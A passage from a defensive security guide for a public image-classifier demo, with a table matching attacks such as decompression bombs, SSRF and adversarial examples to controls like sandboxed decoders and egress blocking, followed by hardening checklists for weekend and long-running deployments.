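The running example would be a better demonstration if visitors could choose between the original network and a robust one from a fixed menu. They could try the same photograph and distance limit on both, and see the alteration fail more often on the robust one. Replacing the original network entirely would spoil the demonstration. Replacement makes more sense for a marketplace filter, provided its owner can accept more mistakes on ordinary pictures.

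### Which control stops which attack

In the table, the gallery serves only finished pictures from a static host, with no uploads, GPU or Gradio. The split server includes the sandboxed, single-use decoder worker. The limits are quotas, step caps and time limits. "Full" means the control closes the route described in that row if it works correctly.

| Attack | Gallery | Split server | No outgoing traffic | Limits | Nightly rebuild | Robust model |
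|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running commands through the decoder | Full | Partial | Partial | None | Partial | None |
| Reading other people's data from decoder memory | Full | Full | None | None | Partial | None |
| Decompression bomb | Full | Partial | None | Partial | Partial | None |
| Reading server files through Gradio | Full | Partial | None | None | Partial | None |
| SSRF | Full | None | Full | None | Partial | None |
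| Stalling Gradio with a malformed upload | Full | None | None | None | Partial | None |
| Flooding the GPU with requests | Full | None | None | Partial | None | None |
| Mining on the GPU after a break-in | Full | Partial | Partial | None | Partial | None |
| Finding an adversarial example by repeated queries | Full | None | None | Partial | None | Partial |
| Uploading an adversarial example made elsewhere | Full | None | None | None | None | Partial |
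| Copying a private model through its answers | Partial | None | None | Partial | None | None |

The split server gets only "Partial" in the first row because an intruder can still exploit the flaw to run commands. Those commands run in a process that has no network access, holds no secrets and lasts only a few seconds. An intruder who can also exploit a kernel flaw may get beyond that process.

A sandbox doesn't stop people from fooling the classifier with misleading pictures or copying the model, because those attacks use the site's ordinary answers. Query detectors can slow some of these attacks, and hiding the scores makes copying less exact. An owner whose weights are already public can ignore the last row.

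### A weekend project and a lasting service

For a weekend project, the gallery is usually the best choice. If the demo has to accept uploads, a reasonable minimum is:

- a hosting platform or rented machine, never a computer on a university or home network;
- no keys in the demo's settings, and no private files on its disk;
- current versions of Gradio and Pillow, rebuilt every week;
- JPEG and PNG only, with a pixel limit, a cap on steps and a spending cap;
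- a separate decoder process with memory and time limits;
- automatic deletion of uploads, and a shutdown date.

Someone who has built the demo can probably add all of this in an afternoon. The separate process is the step most people would be tempted to skip. Without a filter or Landlock, it won't contain a skilled intruder, but it does keep a crash or an enormous image from taking down the whole site.

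A service meant to last for years needs the full split, with the decoder in gVisor or a small virtual machine and the model process in its own container. Its owner should block outgoing traffic and the metadata address, serve any stored files from a separate domain, rebuild every night with automatic tests, and keep 30 days of logs on another machine. The service also needs a published address for reporting flaws and someone to read the alerts, including during holidays. If the owner can't find anyone to do that, they should switch to the gallery when the original author leaves.
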